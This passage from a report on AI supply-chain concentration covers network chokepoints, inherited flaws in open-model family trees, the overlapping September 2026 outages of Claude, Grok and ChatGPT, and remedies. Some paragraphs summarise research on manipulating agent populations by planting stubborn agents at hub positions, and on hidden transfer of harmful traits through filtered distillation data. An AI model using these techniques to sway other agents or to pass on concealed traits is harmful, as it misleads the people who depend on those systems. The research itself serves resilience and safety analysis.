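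To find chokepoints, the team divided the map into communities of closely linked organisations and counted each organisation's neighbours outside its own community. Google has the most, with 574, ahead of OpenAI with 496. Among links concerning computing and hardware, NVIDIA leads with 165 and AMD is second with 48. AMD was not one of the 36, so this ranking is not purely a product of the search. The team infers that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. That is plausible for NVIDIA, but a count of neighbours can't show whether those neighbours could buy the same thing elsewhere. About 55% of all links cross between communities, which suggests that few communities depend on a single bridge.

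A different measure, which ranks organisations by how far upstream they are in the supply of goods and services, puts the chip manufacturer TSMC first, although TSMC is not among the 15 best-connected organisations. A node can matter because of what passes through it, as the low-degree core routers in Doyle's network do.

### Descent among open models

The network that looks most like a scale-free one links open models to the models they were made from. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,556,240 models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and built a network of 685,139 models and 682,785 links. For models with at least five direct descendants, the number of descendants roughly follows a power law with exponent 1.92. This exponent is lower than the 2.5 that Cohen's group used for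 the Internet, so a few hubs have an even larger share of the links.

This network has only about one link per model, so much of it resembles a collection of family trees. Deleting a popular parent would break the network into many pieces, since most of its descendants have no other route to one another. But models made by training the parent further (fine-tuning) or by storing its weights less precisely to save memory (quantisation) would keep running. The removal test would therefore show severe damage even though users might notice nothing.

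Adapters are the exception, because an adapter is a small add-on trained to work with an unchanged base model and is useless without it. Wei and colleagues count 270,177 adapters, about 39% of the network. If a base model disappeared from the platform, people who already had a copy could still use its adapters, but newcomers could not.

The concentration matters more for inherited defects. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 models, 90.1% of those analysed, back to 161 root models. A flaw in one root could in principle reach thousands of descendants, though further training may remove it. Both studies count models rather than use, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model with a million users. The family trees are also incomplete. Only 750,495 of the records that Wei's team collected had valid information about a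 parent, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research which found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

### Agents that talk to one another

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) also repeated the 2000 test directly on AI agents in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*. They studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Their map links each of nearly 40,000 agents to the agents whose posts it commented on. The number of agents commenting on a given agent has a heavy-tailed distribution, but the team concluded that the network is not strictly scale-free.

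Removing 20% of the agents at random left the largest cluster at 78% of its original size, so almost all of the remaining 80% were still connected. Removing the 20% who received comments from the most agents left the cluster at 49%, and removing the 20% who commented on the most agents left it at 15%. Removing just the top 1% of commenters shrank it to 75%, compared with 99% after random removal.

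This is the contrast Albert's group described, and it shows that the conversation is fragile. If the busiest commenters leave, groups of agents lose the exchanges that linked them, but every remaining agent still runs. The map has no nodes for the models and clouds behind the agents, so it can't show the effect of one failing. A failed model would remove all the agents that use it at once, wherever they sit in the conversation. The damage might resemble random removal or a targeted attack, depending on which agents it removed.

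Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied influence instead. They simulated 10,000 agents trying to agree on one of two words, using behaviour extracted from four language models, on networks the researchers designed. Once the agents had settled on a word, the team replaced some of them with agents that always used the other. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share of agents that had to be replaced to change the population's choice was about 3% when the replacements were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were at the least connected nodes.

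The results varied a good deal between models and words, and the average for hubs was 9%, three times the median, but in every condition hubs were at least as effective as random positions. This is a case of failing on, because the attacker leaves the hubs running and uses them to persuade their neighbours, which change their word but keep working.

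## What happens when a widely used AI provider fails or is compromised?

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are in Pacific time and come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026), which compares the companies' incident records.

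| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 6:25 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | 10:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, more errors later | A routing error |

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It didn't name them, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic is one of them. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic's contract covers all the capacity of a data centre called Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported that the rent is $1.25 billion a month.

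*SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese news article by 杨, gave more details the following week, drawing on reporting by The Information. Construction work had hit a power line serving the Memphis site, and SpaceX said the failure had affected Anthropic and Google as well as Grok. The article also says that SpaceX's first two data centres opened with much less backup equipment than other large cloud companies install, because the company had prioritised building quickly. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic did not name an outside supplier in its own statement.

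If it is right, Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI's explanation points to a separate fault. Some users speculated that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three outages.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, told ITPro that its services were working normally. So someone checking only the biggest cloud companies would not have identified the Memphis site as a shared dependency. Claude and Grok are competitors, but a customer who kept one as a backup for the other may have been relying on a single power line for both.

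Ticong calculated that the three services were affected simultaneously for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery. That figure probably overstates how long the worst of the disruption lasted. OpenAI applied its first fix after 34 minutes, and all but two Claude models had recovered by 8:25, according to Anthropic's updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI's notice covered ChatGPT and Codex but not the API that other companies' applications use, so an application built on Claude may have been able to switch to OpenAI even while ChatGPT's users were locked out.

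### How outages spread

In Albert and colleagues' removal test, a failed node disappears and the others keep working as before. But OpenAI's reports on its July 2026 outages describe failures that spread through attempts to manage traffic and restore service.

The longest incident began at 7:44 a.m. on 23 July. OpenAI (2026) traced it to an infrastructure supplier whose maintenance system extended routine work to extra network devices and withdrew routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and the supplier restored the region's connections by about 11:26. The supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then switched on in other regions and discarded traffic. OpenAI fully recovered at 2:26 p.m. It doesn't explain what triggered the protection, though returning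 traffic can resemble a flood. As in Doyle's account of the Internet, a safeguard against one hazard caused harm in another situation.

On 14 July, a routing change inside OpenAI sent far too much web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. That part overloaded, and some users could not open ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. Unused capacity elsewhere did not help because the traffic was not going there. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its safeguards had not stopped the change.

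Automation also restarted an outage on 25 July. Engineers reversed a faulty configuration that had disrupted logins and other functions, but a bug in the deployment system let it through again about 90 minutes later. OpenAI (2026) recorded disruptions of about 51 and 34 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days.

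Backups can also be too small. ilert's *Postmortem Library* describes another July incident, in which OpenAI lost a regional copy of the database behind its identity service during cloud maintenance, and the region's remaining capacity could not carry the full load. When a cloud data centre lost power in December 2024, OpenAI had copies of its databases around the world, but moving a whole region's work elsewhere required manual help from the cloud company. ChatGPT took more than seven and a half hours to recover fully (OpenAI, 2024).

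A supplier failure may stop only some of a provider's services. When a networking company distributed a faulty configuration on 18 November 2025, OpenAI's websites went down for about three hours, but its mobile apps and API kept working (OpenAI, 2025). The 23-provider example simplifies considerably by treating each provider as one node that is either on or off.

### Are outages becoming more common?

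Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which American users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). A date on which two services passed this threshold counts twice.

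The rise is much smaller without Claude, which accounted for 39 of the 51 days. The other three services went from at most 6 days to 12. Ookla compared each day with the service's own median from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, and Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, when few people used it. Those months lower its median, which makes ten times the median easier to reach once it has many more users.

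A large service with a high median has the opposite problem. ChatGPT had only two such days in early 2026, though it accounted for four of the five largest days in the data, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000 reports. The count is reasonable evidence that people noticed more disruption, but it can't show how much less reliable the services became, because it doesn't measure how many requests failed or for how long.

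### Deliberate damage

Unlike an accident, an attack can be aimed at a chosen target. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to Amazon. Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of sites so that customers can keep running if one group fails. In the Emirates, the strikes impaired two of the region's three groups at once. Customers who had spread their work only within that region could still lose service, while those with a working copy in another region could switch to it. The damage to cloud services is clearer than any effect on AI services in particular.

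This attack fits the design argument better than the hub argument. Amazon had prepared for the accidental loss of one site, which is a different hazard from strikes on several. The data centres' location seems to have mattered more than their share of the world's computing.

For an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, the number of dependents matters a great deal. Suppose an attack costs c and succeeds with probability q, and the attacker gains v for each of the n applications that depend on the provider. The attack is worthwhile if

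q × v × n > c.

If an attack costs 100, succeeds one time in ten and yields 1 per application when it succeeds, it becomes profitable once the provider has more than 1,000 applications. The customer who takes the total past 1,000 exposes all the others, but has no reason to consider that when choosing a provider. The provider can improve its security, and halving the attack's chance of success raises the threshold to 2,000 applications, but security has to keep improving as the provider grows.

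In the 23-provider example, the largest provider serves 40 times as many applications as a small one. To be an equally unattractive target, it would need defences that make a successful attack 40 times as expensive, on average. A large company can spend more on security, but it may still spend too little, because its own losses in an attack may be much smaller than its customers'.

The model leaves out attackers with narrower aims. A thief who wants one bank's records gains little from a large provider's other customers, and might prefer to attack a small, badly defended provider. But the model is still a reason to expect large providers to attract more than their share of attacks, which is the assumption behind the 24.7% average loss in the last row of the earlier table.

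### A model that keeps answering

In all the outages above, the service stopped. A compromised or flawed model that keeps running may be worse, because its users don't know they need to switch. Automatic failover systems usually react to error messages or long delays, and a wrong answer need not cause either.

Comparing two models' answers would help catch mistakes if the models' mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated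 errors even when their developers differed.

Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions themselves, since a plausible wrong option attracts people too. Multiple-choice tests also differ from ordinary use. The result still weakens the case for treating a second model as an independent check. The correlation among the best models is a particular problem because a company would normally choose one of them as a backup.

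Models can also acquire weaknesses from one another through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal or a harmful tendency, and had it generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on that data picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out references to it.

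This hidden transfer generally failed when teacher and student started from different base models, so the experiment doesn't imply that a flaw in one company's model will spread unseen to all its competitors. Hidden transfer matters most within the families of related models described earlier. Distillation can also copy visible mistakes in the teacher's outputs if nobody removes them.

### What switching can achieve

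Suppose the largest provider in the 23-provider example fails, and half of its applications can switch to a competitor. The loss falls from 40% of applications to 20%. But the competitors were serving 60% of applications and now have to serve 80%, so they need spare capacity equal to one-third of their usual load. If every application could switch, they would need two-thirds.

| What fails | Which of the largest provider's applications can switch | Applications lost | Spare capacity the other providers need |
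|---|---|---|---|
| Largest provider | None | 40% | None |
| Largest provider | Half | 20% | 33% |
| Largest provider | All | 0% | 67% |
| Two largest, through a shared data centre | Half, all to the second-largest | 65% | None |
| Two largest, through a shared data centre | Half, spread across competitors by size | 53% | 33% |

These figures assume that every application needs the same amount of computing and that any competitor can do the work. If the competitors can handle only 10% more than their current load and turn away the excess, they can take on applications equal to 6% of the total, so 34% of applications lose service even though 20% had a backup arranged. If they accept the excess instead, they may overload and fail their existing customers too.

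In the fourth row, having a backup makes no difference because both providers depend on the same data centre. Even a small overlap matters. If two providers are each down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, an application that uses both will lose both at once for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared data centre, that rises to about 53 minutes, almost all of it caused by the shared site.

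Outages with different causes can also overlap and leave users without a backup, as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out. These overlaps should be much rarer than ones with a shared cause, unless the first outage sends enough users to other providers to cause the second.

### Are large providers safer?

Large providers can afford better security, more engineers and more spare capacity, so spreading applications among small providers could cause more failures in total.

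OpenAI's figures suggest that a large provider can be very reliable for some uses. On its status page, the company reports 99.97% availability for its APIs, equivalent to less than three hours of downtime a year. ChatGPT's availability is 99.26%, or about 65 hours of downtime a year, but that figure combines 16 components. For ordinary conversations, it is 99.95%. These are the company's own averages and don't include a comparison with small providers. The July outages came largely from configuration changes and suppliers' networks, and a company's size doesn't remove those risks. OpenAI said that greater scale slowed the recovery in December 2024.

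How much more reliable a large provider must be than small ones depends on how the harm grows with the size of an outage. If losing 40% of applications at once is 40 times as bad as losing 1%, a provider with 40% of applications only has to fail less often than each of 40 small providers serving the same applications. But if the harm grows with the square of the number of applications lost, because large outages are harder to work around, the large provider has to fail less than one-fortieth as often. The square is only an assumption, but it shows how a large provider could fail less often than small ones and still cause more harm overall.

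The comparison also assumes that the small providers are independent. Forty small companies that rent from one cloud could all go offline together if that cloud fails, and they could also have the weaker security of small firms.

### Remedies

For ordinary outages, the most direct remedy is tested failover. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. This can reveal practical obstacles that signing a contract with a second provider wouldn't. After the outage of 23 July, OpenAI promised similar work on its own systems, including more practice at recovering from the loss of a region. But customers can't test on their own whether competitors would have enough capacity if everyone switched at once, which would take a joint exercise or a regulator's stress test.

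Testing also won't uncover a shared data centre if both services are working that day, so customers need to know what their providers depend on. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge the risk of a repeat when providers leave the causes of overlapping failures unclear. Anthropic's rental of computers in Memphis was public before September, but customers couldn't tell from that which requests ran there or whether those requests could run elsewhere. Publishing all of this could help attackers choose targets, so confidential disclosure to regulators and major customers seems better for the most sensitive details.

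Financial regulators already have some of the necessary powers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and puts critical suppliers under direct oversight. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google but no company that specialises in foundation models. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate critical third parties to the financial sector, and regulators can then demand information from them and set resilience requirements.

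Both regimes let supervisors examine risks that no single bank can see. But they cover only finance, and hospitals and software companies may use the same models. Supervisors also need to know which suppliers matter before they can designate them. A data centre's owner could be two contracts away from the bank, so supervisors would need to trace the supply chain beyond the bank's direct suppliers.

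Interoperability measures make it easier to switch providers. The EU's Data Act, for example, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and bans switching charges from January 2027. Common formats reduce the engineering work, but a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so each AI application still needs testing on its backup model.

Antitrust measures can reduce concentration directly. Splitting the example's largest provider into two equal companies would lower the largest share of applications that one provider's failure could take down from 40% to 25%, and the HHI from 0.247 to 0.167. But if the two new companies shared a data centre, its failure would still take down 40% of applications, and if they used copies of the same model, both would have its flaws. A breakup would also take years, whereas a company can test its backup within a month.
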